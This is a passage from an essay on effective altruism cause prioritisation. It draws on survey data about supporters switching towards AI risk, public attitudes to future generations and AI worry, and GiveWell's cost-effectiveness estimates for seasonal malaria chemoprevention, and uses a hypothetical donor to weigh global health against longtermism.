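In Rethink Charity's 2019 survey of effective altruists, 42 per cent of respondents had switched their main cause since joining the movement. Of those who switched, 57 per cent had moved away from global poverty and 54 per cent had moved towards the long-term future. Most people who switched had started with poverty, so it would have lost supporters even if they had switched at random. But switching still favoured the long-term future. When respondents had to choose one broad cause, 84 per cent of those who chose global poverty had never switched, compared with less than half of those who chose the long-term future. Highly engaged people were also more likely to have switched.

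The movement's choice of causes also affects who joins. In the 2023 supplementary survey, almost a third of respondents thought they probably wouldn't have got involved if the movement had ignored the causes that interested them at the time. After people join, job opportunities can widen the gap. A commenter on Elsey and Moss's report noted that 80,000 Hours promoted careers in AI safety and that its job board was increasingly full of jobs in the field. Someone who wants to work on malaria may take a job at a health ministry and rarely see other effective altruists. She would look disengaged in the survey, if she took it at all, even though her priorities hadn't changed.

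People also leave over the choice of causes. Moss says that in 2019, disagreement about causes was the second most common reason respondents gave for losing interest in the movement. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that people who rated longtermist causes highly were more satisfied with the movement, while those who favoured neartermist causes were slightly less satisfied. In the 2020 data, among the most engaged respondents, those who had joined several years earlier were less neartermist than recent recruits. Moss thought this was roughly what he would expect if neartermists had been dropping out, but found it odd that the pattern appeared only in the most engaged group.

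Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* covers 398 people who responded in December 2023 and January 2024, after the collapse of FTX. Over the previous year, 39 per cent had become less engaged and 29 per cent more engaged. Of the 304 who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 22 per cent named the movement's choice of causes as a very important reason, and 16 per cent named too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. These categories overlap, since about two-thirds of the people who complained about causes were complaining about that focus.

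Sixteen per cent of 304 is about 49 people. That is not a trivial number, but leadership, scandals and a lack of diversity bothered people about as often. Rethink Priorities asked why people were dissatisfied, not why they had disengaged, so its answers don't show how many of the 39 per cent pulled back because of AI.

Some evidence counts against a large exodus. In the 2024 survey, people who rated global poverty highly were about as likely to say they would stay in the movement as people who rated it low. But people who had already left in disgust were unlikely to fill in the questionnaire. The post-FTX survey has the same problem, since it reached people through an email to previous respondents and a post on the movement's forum.

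Of the three explanations, persuasion has the most direct evidence, though that evidence comes only from people who stayed. Moss has suggested using the reported switching rate to predict how many neartermists should remain among those who joined in a given year. If later surveys found fewer than predicted, some neartermists had probably left. Following the same people for several years, including after they left, would give a better answer.

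### The attitudes that go with AI risk

People who favour AI risk tend to differ from other effective altruists in more than their view of the future. In 2022, respondents said whether they agreed with several statements about how to do good:

| Statement, in brief | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| I'm comfortable supporting projects with a low probability of a high impact | 66% | 19% |
| Effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good | 46% | 37% |
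| I endorse being roughly risk-neutral, even if that makes it likelier that I have no impact | 37% | 41% |
| Most of the future's expected value lies in digital minds or other non-biological beings | 27% | 43% |
| The movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics | 23% | 46% |

A risk-neutral donor thinks a 1 per cent chance of saving 100 lives is exactly as good as saving one life for certain. Digital minds would be computer programs that have experiences, if they are possible.

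People who agreed with any one of the first four statements were more likely to agree with the others. The correlations ran from 0.21 to 0.47, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These are fairly strong for single survey questions, but too weak to mean that people accept or reject all four together. Those who agreed with the statements also tended to rate AI risk higher and global poverty and climate change lower. Agreement was much more weakly related to ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security, although effective altruists usually group both with AI as longtermist causes.

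The survey can't show why AI is different, but there is a plausible explanation. Pandemics have killed millions of people, and governments own thousands of nuclear weapons. A person can want to prevent the next outbreak without having any opinion about the distant future or holding beliefs that public health officials would find unusual. An AI catastrophe has no precedent, and the benefits of working to prevent one are harder to observe. For years, accepting the argument about AI risk also meant trusting it when most experts were silent, as Karnofsky eventually did. In 2024, people who rated AI risk highly were more likely to reject deferring to mainstream experts. Anyone who expects most of the future's value to lie in digital minds also has an obvious reason to care how AI turns out.

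Part of the difference may be statistical. In 2022, half of all respondents rated biosecurity a near-top priority. When so many people give the same answer, there is less disagreement for their other attitudes to predict. This explanation fits nuclear security less well, since respondents generally rated it well below biosecurity.

Moss suspects that the division between the two groups of causes has more to do with how people treat evidence than with how they feel about the long or near term. His data give this some support, since comfort with low-probability projects predicted a preference for longtermist causes about as well as did agreement that the long-term future matters most. If he is right, Ruth may differ from a donor to AI safety mainly in the evidence she needs before she gives, and the two might have similar views about the child born in 2300.

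### How many value future people but doubt AI risk?

Some effective altruists may, like Ruth, care about future people but not think AI safety should get their money. The surveys are consistent with this, but they don't show how large the group is.

The statement about the long-term future tests support for strong longtermism, the second claim on Ruth's list. She accepts only the first claim, so she would probably be among the 37 per cent who disagreed, as would someone who doesn't care about future people at all. Moss himself calls the wording "quite strong" and says people can be clearly longtermist without agreeing with the statement.

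The answers peaked at "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree", with fewer people choosing the middle. This suggests that effective altruists are divided over whether the far future should come first. It doesn't mean that some value future generations and others don't.

A different question in 2020 gave a different result, with 68.5 per cent of respondents agreeing with a statement of longtermism and 17.7 per cent disagreeing. Moss mentioned these figures in a comment without giving the statement's wording. Longtermism may have lost support by 2022, or the earlier statement may have been milder. Because answers on this subject are so sensitive to wording, neither year's result can replace a direct question about whether future people count equally.

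Neither the 2022 report nor the 2024 one, including the appendices, gives the number of people who value the future but rank AI risk low. Both give correlations instead. In 2022, agreement with the statement about the long-term future correlated at 0.457 with a preference for longtermist causes over neartermist ones, which means the two share only about a fifth of their variation (0.457 squared). Many people must therefore have departed from the pattern, but the correlation doesn't show in which direction, and the longtermist causes included biosecurity and nuclear security as well as AI.

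About 70 per cent of respondents in 2024 rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, so at most about 30 per cent can have valued future people and rated AI risk lower. Some of that 30 per cent won't have valued future people, and some will have thought AI safety deserved significant resources anyway. In the supplementary survey, at most around 10 per cent of respondents would have given AI risk no resources.

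Even the upper limit leaves out some people with doubts, because respondents were rating what the movement as a whole should prioritise. Ruth could rate AI safety near the top because she thinks a movement with billions of dollars ought to put a lot into it, and still spend her own money on bednets. A low rating also doesn't show which claim on Ruth's list a person rejects.

The best sign that a group like Ruth's exists comes from the 2019 survey. Respondents rated individual causes, then chose one of several broad areas. Among those who had rated climate change a top priority, 46 per cent chose "Long Term Future/Catastrophic and Existential Risk Reduction". The figure was 55 per cent for biosecurity and 60 per cent for nuclear security. Many of these people presumably cared about the future and feared something other than AI. But about one in six respondents with a top priority had more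 than one, so some will have rated AI just as highly. The label also covered catastrophes that could happen next year, so some may have chosen it without being concerned about the distant future.

In 2022, 63.6 per cent of respondents gave their highest rating to a longtermist cause, but only 46 per cent agreed that the long-term future matters most, so at least 18 per cent or so favoured a longtermist cause without accepting strong longtermism. Between 2022 and 2024, the average rating of AI risk rose while agreement that the long-term future matters most fell slightly. The growth in support for work on AI risk was therefore probably not due to more people accepting strong longtermism.

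To count people like Ruth, researchers would need to ask separately whether future people matter equally, whether AI threatens them and whether more money would help. Rethink Priorities has already tested some suitable questions on the public. *Longtermism summary* describes one scale for presentism, the view that people alive now should come before those not yet born, and another for the belief that nobody can do much about the distant future. Ruth would score low on the first scale and might well score high on the second. If effective altruists answered both and rated AI risk, Rethink Priorities could report how many share both her concern for the future and her choice of charity.

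## What the public thinks about future people, poverty and AI

Only about 1 per cent of American adults know what effective altruism is, so most of the public has formed its priorities without hearing the movement's arguments. That estimate comes from Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, a survey of 4,890 US adults between July and September 2024. About 12 per cent claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but few could explain it. About 5 per cent claimed to have heard of longtermism, compared with 8 per cent for "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had invented.

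Rethink Priorities repeated the survey with about 5,600 people between February and April 2025. It adjusted both sets of results to match the US population on age, income, education, party and other traits. But the first survey recruited volunteers from online panels, and people who join panels may differ from the rest of the country in ways that no adjustment can correct. Open Philanthropy, which funded work on both global health and AI risk, paid for the first survey.

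### Important causes and causes worth a donation

Each respondent read short descriptions of ten causes. One group rated how important each cause was, and a separate group rated how strongly they supported or opposed donors giving money to it.

In 2025, the public rated cancer research most important, with an average of 8.9 out of 10, followed by mental health with 8.6. Global health and development came fifth. AI risk and existential risk, listed separately, were both in the bottom half. Effective altruists, by contrast, rate global health and AI risk about equally.

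The differences were smaller than the ranking suggests. Farmed animal welfare and climate change had the lowest averages, at 7.4, while civil rights and nuclear weapons averaged 8.3. Global health, AI risk and existential risk fell between them. Most Americans seem willing to call almost any serious problem important when doing so requires no sacrifice, and these ratings are a poor guide to what they would give up to solve one.

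Support varied a little more between causes when the question was about donations. On a scale from −3 (opposed) to +3 (supportive), donations to cancer research averaged 2.4 and those to mental health 2.2. AI risk had the joint lowest average, 1.1, which is still mild support. Global health scored higher than AI risk but well below cancer research. Rethink Priorities estimated from the 2024 answers that 69 per cent of adults would be more supportive of donating to cancer research than to global health.

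For most causes, the ratings for importance and for donations were closely related. Nuclear weapons were the exception, with one of the four highest scores for importance but, along with AI risk, the lowest for donations. Rethink Priorities suspects that people don't know of any donation that would make nuclear war less likely. If so, they accept that the danger is serious but aren't convinced that donating would help, which was Karnofsky's position on AI in 2010.

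AI risk doesn't show the same gap, because it ranked fairly low with the public on both questions. But nobody answered both, so some people could have thought AI extremely important and donations useless without the averages showing it.

The low ranking of global health may have more to do with distance in space than in time. The description of mental health mentioned access to care in the United States, and in the comments on the 2025 results, Jamie Elsey of Rethink Priorities said domestic concerns probably explained quite a bit of its support. Americans were also unenthusiastic about a strong version of the argument behind the Giving What We Can pledge. Half of the 2024 respondents were asked about the view that most people in the United States could give 10 per cent of their income to help people in poor countries, and that it would be morally good to do so. More than three times as many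 strongly disagreed as strongly agreed.

Many people may not realise how rich they are by world standards. Those with household incomes of $50,000 to $79,999 before tax guessed, on average, that they were better off than 43 per cent of the world's households. Giving What We Can's calculator puts a family of four with $50,000 after tax above roughly 83 per cent. Rethink Priorities doubts that correcting this mistake would change many minds, since people compare themselves with those around them and have bills to pay.

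Democrats rated global health noticeably higher than Republicans did, but the parties differed little on AI risk. After the government's aid cuts in early 2025, Republicans' average rating of the importance of global health was a quarter of a point lower than in 2024, but the change in the country as a whole was too small to be statistically reliable. Rethink Priorities planned a third survey for later in 2025, which it hoped would show whether the decline continued, but it does not appear to have published any results.

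### Worry about AI

Both surveys also included a question about how much people worry, in their daily lives, about the effects AI might have on them and on society. Rethink Priorities had already used it in 2023:

| How much people worry | April 2023 | July–September 2024 | February–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 19% | 19% |
| Only a little bit | 44% | 41% | 37% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 27% | 29% |
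| A lot, or nearly all the time | about 8% | 14% | about 15% |

Worry about AI rose between 2023 and 2024 and barely changed after that. According to Rethink Priorities' *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, it may have been levelling off as people got used to the technology, though a major event involving AI could raise it again. In early 2025, 56 per cent of adults still worried only a little or not at all.

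More recent polls also find widespread unease. YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 American citizens a list of feelings about advances in AI and let them choose as many as they liked. Of these, 54 per cent chose "cautious" and 47 per cent "concerned". Neither answer shows how much a person worries, so these figures can't be used to extend the trend in the table.

Even people who think AI is likely to make humanity extinct seldom treat it as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Twenty-seven per cent said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. Roughly nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, left AI out of their top two.

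A voter with only two choices may care about AI but put rent and healthcare first, or may think that no politician can do anything about it, so "don't care" is too strong. Some respondents had probably never considered the question before and didn't mean "likely" as a forecaster would. The same figures imply that most voters who put AI in their top two did not expect extinction. They were presumably worried about something else, such as jobs.

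This suggests that persuading voters of the danger won't be enough to build public support for AI safety. It also suggests that voters can want action on AI without believing that it threatens human survival, let alone accepting a theory about the far future. Rethink Priorities' *Testing framings of EA and longtermism* compared names for related ideas and found that the public consistently liked "longtermism" less than the alternatives, while "global catastrophic risk reduction" did relatively well.

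### Two reasons to put the present first

None of these polls shows whether people who rank AI risk low care less about future generations or doubt that anyone can help them. A pilot study at Rethink Priorities came closer to distinguishing the two. The researchers started with a large set of statements about the future and used factor analysis to find groups of statements that the same people tend to accept or reject together. They found two groups and made a scale from each.

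The first scale measures presentism with five statements, including that we should "focus on helping people now rather than those who are not born yet". The second has four statements and measures "pessimistic ability", the researchers' term for pessimism about our ability to affect the distant future. One of these is that trying to change things thousands of years away is "a waste of resources".

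To check that the scales measure different things, the researchers showed respondents a short argument that we have a special obligation to people who are suffering today. Agreement with the argument correlated strongly with presentism but only weakly with pessimism. One would expect this, because the argument is about whom we owe help, not whether helping future people would work.

The respondents then made four choices between policies. In one, they placed themselves on a seven-point scale between more government spending on schools and hospitals and more on reducing threats that could destroy humanity. Another choice was between research to help people alive today and research that may improve the world hundreds of years from now. According to the write-up, signed DM, people tended to favour the present if they put living people first, and also if they thought we couldn't influence the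 distant future.

This is the closest that surveys of the public have come to Ruth's mix of low presentism and probable pessimism. But in the pilot, people who scored high on one scale also tended to score high on the other, so her combination of views is less common than it would be if the two attitudes were unrelated. The write-up doesn't report how many people held it.

The two attitudes may go together for an innocent reason, such as a general lack of interest in the distant future. Some people may also use one to excuse the other, because saying that nothing can be done for future people is more comfortable than saying that they don't matter. Ruth's critics could accuse her of this, but the charge is less plausible because she already gives to poor people on the other side of the world whom she will never meet.

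People can also be pessimistic about the distant future without doubting the value of AI safety work. Someone might think it absurd to plan for the year 5000 and still believe that better security at an AI company would prevent a disaster next year. The policy choices don't separate these views well, because a threat that may destroy humanity could also kill people alive today.

The sample was small, and the education question used British qualifications, so the respondents were probably not American. On average they supported the argument for helping people today and were neutral about an argument for putting the far future first, perhaps because many were unsure what to think of it. The researchers had earlier tried to measure support for person-affecting views, which hold that an act is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. They gave up because respondents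 found the question very hard to understand. Much of the philosophical argument about future people depends on whether person-affecting views are right, and surveys may never show what most of the public thinks of them.

### Do people who care about distant generations neglect the living?

Some critics of longtermism suspect that its supporters care about future people at the expense of those alive now. *Caring for present and future generations alike* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) tested this in six studies with 4,032 participants in total. The participants came from a website that pays people to take part in research, and few had any connection with the longtermist movement.

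Participants first completed the Longtermism Beliefs Scale, rating from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with each of seven statements for generations living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million years from now. The researchers classed someone as a longtermist if their average was at least 75 for the nearest generation and no lower for the later ones. About 24 per cent of participants across the six studies met this standard, compared with 23.5 per cent in earlier work with the scale.

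Participants then sorted people, animals and other things into circles of moral concern. The innermost circle scored 3, and anything outside the moral boundary scored 0. In the first study, longtermists gave a person living in 100,000 years an average of 1.35, compared with 0.59 from everyone else. The two groups' averages were much closer for a person living in 100 years, at 1.69 and 1.37.

Longtermists also gave slightly higher scores than non-longtermists to people and things that exist now. The researchers combined all six studies and put the difference at 0.37 standard deviations for present entities and 0.77 for future ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly picked longtermist would show more concern for the present than a randomly picked non-longtermist about 60 per cent of the time, and more concern for the future about 71 per cent of the time.

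"Present entities" included dolphins and old forests, so the overall figure is weak evidence about concern for the global poor. The closest measure is the score for outgroups, such as people with different religious beliefs. Longtermists scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on this in the first study and 0.34 higher in the largest one, which had 1,166 participants. In a study of 521 people, the gap was 0.13 and could easily have been due to chance.

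The longtermists' own ratings also suggest that they still care about the living. In the first study, they gave outgroups an average of 1.74, higher than their score for people living even 100 years from now. By this measure, they care about future people more than others do, but not as much as they care about people alive today.

But participants didn't have to choose between present and future people. They could put everyone in the innermost circle, whereas a donor with $5,500 has to leave somebody out. Syropoulos and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that if people had to choose, longtermists might still put the future first, or fewer people might count as longtermists. One question did ask whether participants felt obliged to protect future generations even if it meant some sacrifices today. In the largest study, longtermists averaged 71 out of 100 on this question and everyone else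 averaged 29. The wording doesn't make clear who would make these sacrifices, and a comfortable American giving up a holiday is very different from a family in Guinea going without bednets.

Most people lean towards those alive now when a question makes them choose between present and future people. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) note that earlier research has generally found this. In two samples that Rethink Priorities analysed for the discussion of *Older people may place less moral value on the far future*, between 47 and 61 per cent of respondents thought it more important to prioritise people alive now than to treat future people as equals, while between 18 and 34 per cent thought the reverse.

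The scale's seven statements, which Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) list in a further set of eight studies, mix values with beliefs about what is possible. The 24 per cent is therefore not the share of Americans who value future people equally. One statement says that we can steer the long-term future onto a better course. Ruth might reject it, and if she thinks our influence fades over a million years, she will give lower answers for the later generations. The researchers would then not class her as a longtermist, even though she values everyone in those generations equally.

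Other statements are so easy to accept that people with no special concern for the future may still score high on the scale. Hardly anyone would deny, for example, that it's important to consider the long-term consequences of our decisions. In an early version with a seven-point scale, participants who first considered people 100 years away gave that generation an average of 6.1.

The order of the questions also affected the answers. Participants who considered people 10,000 years away first gave them an average of 6.05, but those who started with people 100 years away gave that more distant generation only 5.52. They apparently had no settled opinion about people in 10,000 years and formed one by comparing them with whichever generation came up first. The researchers solved this by showing all the generations side by side, but donors don't see them that way when they choose a charity.

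In the later studies, about 20 per cent of participants had strong and equal concern for every generation. One of these studies set its cut-off at the sample's own average for the nearest generation, so the result depends partly on how everyone else answered. The samples also leaned left, with Democrats outnumbering Republicans by more than two to one in the largest study. The research establishes only that a substantial minority of Americans say they are concerned about very distant generations, and that those people don't seem to care less about anyone alive today.

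They don't necessarily worry about AI, either. In the study that used the early seven-point version, concern for future generations correlated most strongly with concern about climate change (0.41 to 0.50), and less strongly with concern about nuclear war and pandemics (0.23 to 0.28). The list of threats also included AI, but the article's main text gives no correlation for it.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

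Critics also often charge that warnings about AI catastrophe draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased algorithms and invasions of privacy. If they are right, AI safety work has a downside beyond the money spent on it.

Surveys offer some evidence against it. In the 2025 Pulse survey, respondents rated several statements from −3 (disagree) to +3 (agree). A statement of concern about bias and privacy averaged 1.4, and one about severe dangers from AI averaged 1.2. A third statement, that we should focus on ethical problems such as bias instead of more speculative harms, averaged 1.0. A statement in favor of speeding up AI development to get the benefits sooner averaged −0.3.

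Taken literally, the statement about severe dangers conflicts with the one about focusing on ethics instead, but people who agreed with one tended to agree with the other. The correlation in 2024 was 0.49. Rethink Priorities thinks that most people differ only in how concerned they are about AI in general, and that mainly advocates treat the two kinds of risk as competing. People who agreed with either warning were also less likely to want faster development, which they would not have been if they were agreeing with every statement they read.

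Experiments are better than correlations for showing how people respond to a warning about extinction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments, with 10,800 participants, for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. People were much more worried about immediate harms than catastrophe to begin with.

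This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that people have a fixed amount of worry and worrying about extinction uses it up. But critics are often more concerned about institutions, which do have fixed amounts of time and money. A legislative committee that spends its only hearing of the month on runaway AI can't spend it on biased hiring software, even if every member is worried about both, and a foundation can't give the same money to two causes. The participants also read only a few headlines, which is very different from years of news coverage, and they weren't deciding what to regulate or fund.

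The experiments also didn't test whether attention to AI reduces donations to the global poor. A donor might read about AI, remain just as concerned about malaria, and still move half of her donations to AI work. To find out how often that happens, researchers would need to track where donors and foundations give their money before and after they become worried about AI.

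## The case for putting global health first while valuing future people

Someone can believe that most of what matters morally lies in the far future and still put global health first. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and head of its global health and wellbeing work, took roughly this view in 2021. In 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, he says he is very sympathetic to the idea that ethical value is "vastly loaded out into the far future". But he doubts that this idea should guide what people do, since they may have little ability to predict or influence the far future. His team had stopped calling its work "neartermism", partly because the name suggested a theory about the worth of future people that they didn't hold.

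Berger thought the world had too few longtermists, and he wasn't trying to talk anyone out of longtermism. He favored global health mainly because of the opportunities it offers. Donors can save a great many lives, learn along the way whether their plans are working, and look back with good reason to think they made a difference.

### How donors learn what works

Berger thinks the most basic benefit of feedback is that people can see what works and do more of it. Campaigns to free hens from battery cages won some early victories, and their funding then grew more than tenfold. In malaria, a trial can show that a new kind of net works 20 per cent better where mosquitoes resist the old insecticide. Each such gain is modest, but many of them compound, and Berger suspects that working without feedback is a bigger disadvantage than people assume.

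Seasonal malaria chemoprevention is a good test of how far this argument holds. Health workers give young children a monthly course of antimalarial medicine during the season when malaria spreads most. GiveWell (2026) has recommended more than $500 million in grants to one such programme, run by the charity Malaria Consortium.

Seven randomised trials provided strong evidence that the medicine prevents malaria, according to GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2017), but they were too small to detect an effect on deaths from all causes. In the two studies that measured the effect of the medicine alone, five of 1,139 untreated children and four of 1,122 treated children died, according to a critical post, *GiveWell should fund an SMC replication*. With deaths this rare, a trial would need tens of thousands of children to detect a realistic difference.

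GiveWell therefore has to infer much of the effect on deaths from the effect on malaria. In *Malaria Consortium — SMC in Karamoja, Uganda in 2024 and Nampula, Mozambique*, GiveWell expected the medicine to cut malaria deaths by about 60 per cent during the months when children take it. *Evaluation of seasonal malaria chemoprevention in two areas* reports that studies of large programmes also suggest an important effect on hospital admissions and deaths. However, in *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024), GiveWell lists among its doubts an observational study that found smaller effects at scale than the trials did.

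A summary of GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023) gives an example from Nigeria, where each monthly course of malaria medicine costs $1.37 and the average child gets 4.4 courses a year, or about $6 of medicine and delivery. A $3,000 donation therefore covers about 500 children, and GiveWell expects it to prevent one death among them. That estimate depends on how many of the children malaria would have killed, what share of those deaths fall in the high season (GiveWell says 70 per cent), how many the medicine prevents, and whether someone else would have paid for it.

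GiveWell's estimate for a larger grant, for work in countries including Burkina Faso and Nigeria, was similar. It estimated that $57 million would treat 7.2 million children at $7.92 each and save 18,215 lives at $3,132 each, or one life for every 395 children treated.

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives these averages for the money it directed between 2022 and 2024:

| Programme | Cost of the help itself | Cost per life saved |
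|---|---|---|
| Seasonal malaria medicine | about $7 per child | $4,000 |
| Malaria nets | about $6 per net | $5,500 |
| Vitamin A supplements | about $2 per child per year | $3,500 |
| Cash incentives for vaccination in northern Nigeria | about $146 per infant | $4,500 |

Programmes with very different costs per child can have similar costs per life saved. Vaccinating an infant through the incentive programme costs about 70 times as much as giving a child vitamin A for a year, but the cost per life saved is less than a third higher.

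The $4,000 figure for malaria medicine is much less certain than the $7 figure. An older GiveWell estimate, quoted in The Life You Can Save's *Malaria Consortium*, was $2,041, and GiveWell (2024) generally expects the cost of saving a life to keep rising. In one of its calculations, GiveWell cuts the reported coverage by about 15 per cent because the surveys rely on carers remembering what happened several weeks earlier. In *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities*, GiveWell admits to larger problems. It had taken some disease data too much at face value, and it was unsure how to count programmes that overlap. A child in northern Nigeria may get a net, malaria medicine, vaccines and an antibiotic, so assessing each programme separately could count the same saved life more than once.

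GiveWell acts on what it learns. *Malaria Consortium — SMC Expansion in Chad* reports that GiveWell made a final "exit grant" to the programme in Chad in 2023, re-examined its analysis, and resumed funding the next year on a smaller scale. GiveWell is also supporting a randomised trial in Malawi, because resistance to one of the usual drugs is widespread in that part of Africa.

A benefit that is easy to measure can still be small compared with one that is hard to measure. Berger accepts this objection, and told 80,000 Hours that making feedback the goal would be "obviously myopic". His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, also pointed out that some AI safety researchers get quick feedback, because they can test whether they have fixed a fault in an existing system.

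Showing that a fix works on today's AI systems doesn't establish how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophe. GiveWell faces a similar problem when it estimates how many deaths are averted by preventing malaria cases, but it can reduce the uncertainty with records of how many children malaria kills, while no such records exist for AI catastrophes.

Donors who trust GiveWell are also trusting judgements that no trial can replace. To choose between a programme that saves lives and one that raises incomes, GiveWell must decide how much a life is worth compared with a higher income. GiveWell (2017) says its estimates have so many limitations that it also gives significant weight to an organisation's track record and the strength of the evidence.

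### People who need help now

Berger says most people who work on global health do so mainly because they see suffering they can prevent cheaply and want to prevent it, not for any of these reasons. As a student, he spent time working at a school in India and walked past begging children every day on his way there. He feared that giving them money would keep them out of school, so he promised himself he would donate to the best charity he could find. He later searched online for "best charity" and found GiveWell.

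A child who needs malaria medicine this season has a claim on a donor that doesn't depend on a forecast about AI or on whether the future will be long. In the comments on Young (2022), *EA and Global Poverty. Let's Gather Evidence*, a self-described longtermist says he believes future people matter and still thinks it is bad for people to die of malaria.

*Why I am probably not a longtermist* (Melchin, 2021) gives this position a more definite moral basis. Denise Melchin cares about people's wellbeing whenever they live, and wants to leave the world in a good state. But she thinks getting people out of misery matters much more than creating additional happy people, and she wants to give extra weight to the values of those suffering most. If everyone had a life as good as hers, she would be happy to work on making the future "big and long".

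But people born later may be in misery too. If Ruth counts a child in 2300 equally, she can't set that child's suffering aside because it will happen later. She also can't say that she is helping a particular person she can picture, because a malaria programme treats hundreds of children for each life it saves, and nobody ever finds out which child would have died.

A better version of the argument is that only people alive now can protect a child from malaria this year, while a poor child in 2300 will have contemporaries who may be far richer than we are. This gives Ruth a reason to help the living first with most kinds of suffering. The argument doesn't apply to extinction, because if everyone dies this century, nobody will be alive in 2300 to reverse it.

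### What the 2025 aid cuts changed

The need for private money grew suddenly in 2025 because a US funding freeze disrupted malaria programmes shortly before the season began. GiveWell's *Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps* describes one response, an April recommendation of about $3.2 million for Guinea, Mali, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Togo and Benin, where the US President's Malaria Initiative had been due to pay for preparations. The money paid for planning, training, non-drug supplies and keeping key staff. GiveWell expected the campaigns to reach about 4.5 million children.

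If the medicine saves one life for every 395 children, as GiveWell estimated for the $57 million grant, cancelling all these campaigns for a season would have led to roughly 11,000 more deaths. This assumes that the medicine saves lives at the same rate in these six countries as in the places that grant covered, and that nobody else would have stepped in. The second assumption probably makes the figure too high. The figure also covers only one programme in six countries, so it is not an estimate of total deaths from the aid cuts.

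The $3.2 million works out at about 70 cents a child, because other funders were still paying for the medicine. On the pessimistic guess that the grants made the difference for only a tenth of the children, they would have saved about 1,100 lives for roughly $2,800 each, not counting what the other funders spent. That is cheaper than GiveWell's usual average. GiveWell could also recover some of the money if it turned out not to be needed.

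Emergencies like this strengthen the case for global health without making the far future less important. A well-funded problem can become neglected within weeks when a government stops paying. Donors who had passed over malaria because large institutions were already dealing with it had reason to reconsider. In the same report that gives the number of lives it expects to save, GiveWell says it is still monitoring funding changes in 2026 and looking for cost-effective ways to respond.

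### Gambles that average out

Many people prefer global health because they don't want to stake their donations on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. The computer scientist Boaz Barak writes in *Why I am not a longtermist* (2022), "The probabilities are too small to reason about." He compares such figures to a measurement reported with more precision than the instrument can give. Masrani warns in *Against longtermism* (2020) that by "fiddling with the numbers", someone could use calculations about the far future to argue against funding any charity at all.

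Melchin objects to such bets from experience rather than in principle. When she has made decisions using rough estimates of expected value, the predicted benefits haven't materialised. She and Berger both prefer what Karnofsky called "cluster thinking", which means giving limited weight to any single argument, however large the number it produces, and looking for an option that several different considerations support. Berger still wants to maximise expected value, but he doesn't think multiplying a long chain of guesses is a reliable way to do it.

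Donating to bednets is a gamble too, especially for a small donor. Ruth's $5,500 saves one life on average by slightly lowering the risk of death for many people. If those risks are independent, the chance that her donation saves nobody in a given year is about 37 per cent (e⁻¹, where e is about 2.718). If she gives the same amount every year for ten years, the chance that she saves nobody falls to about 1 in 22,000.

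Ruth can therefore be confident about the total even if she is unsure about any one year. Ten years of donations to AI safety don't average out like this, because they all go towards preventing the same catastrophe, which either happens or doesn't. Some risks in global health don't average out either. If drug resistance spreads, or GiveWell has overestimated what the medicine does, every donation to the programme achieves less than expected.

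In an interview with Matthews that *June Open Thread* quotes, Singer asks for a "reasonably compelling story" about how to reduce a risk, which is less demanding than certainty. Work on asteroids meets this standard because astronomers can look for ones on a collision course and engineers can work out how to deflect them. A donor who applied the standard could fund some work on unlikely disasters while turning down proposals whose backers can't explain how the money would help. Whether AI safety work meets it depends on the project, and Barak says his objections don't apply to AI risks that are likely within the next decade.

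One reader of Melchin's post argued that even if nobody yet knows how to influence the far future, that isn't a reason to buy bednets. If an asteroid were approaching and we weren't sure how to stop it, he said, we should spend heavily on finding out. Donors could also invest their money until a good opportunity came along.

This is a fair reply to someone who thinks the future matters most and is only unsure how to help. It is less persuasive if donors could be just as unsure after several years of research, during which children will die of malaria. Melchin hadn't ruled out changing her mind. She doubted that people could reliably influence the world for more than a century or so, but made an exception for events that humanity could never recover from, including extinction. She planned to look into whether anyone could prevent them.

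### Would later generations benefit too?

A donor may not have to choose between helping people in poverty and helping future people. In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) accepts that people alive now might determine whether intelligent life survives and spreads through the galaxy. If they do, he thinks helping people escape poverty and get an education is about as likely to improve the outcome as almost anything else. If they don't, "it will have been a good thing to do anyway".

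According to a Prindle Institute article (2022), this might work because fairer societies, whose members have had the chance to realise their potential, may respond better to future crises. A commenter on Young's post, a longtermist for about 30 years, raises a related worry that a society which gets used to letting children die of cheaply curable diseases will lower its idea of how good it could be. He would still prefer a galaxy-wide civilisation with that fault to none, but wants a better one.

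Berger takes an economic version from the researcher Carl Shulman. Suppose you had saved a neighbour's life 10,000 years ago. The neighbour and his descendants would have had ideas and traded with other people, which would have brought later progress forward slightly. If progress came a millionth of a year sooner, perhaps a hundred more people would be alive today. That effect would be far larger than saving one life, and you couldn't have predicted it. This is an example of cluelessness, which means being unable to tell whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance.

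The main objection to this case is that it relies on a coincidence. GiveWell chose malaria medicine because it saves children's lives cheaply now. The same programme may also help people in the year 3000, but it would be surprising if it were the best way to help them, since nobody chose it for that purpose. One reader of Singer's column thought it "extremely unlikely" that fighting poverty reduces existential risk as much as direct work such as AI safety research, and said that Singer needed to explain why he believed otherwise.

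I think this objection succeeds against Singer's claim that fighting poverty is as good for the future as almost anything else.

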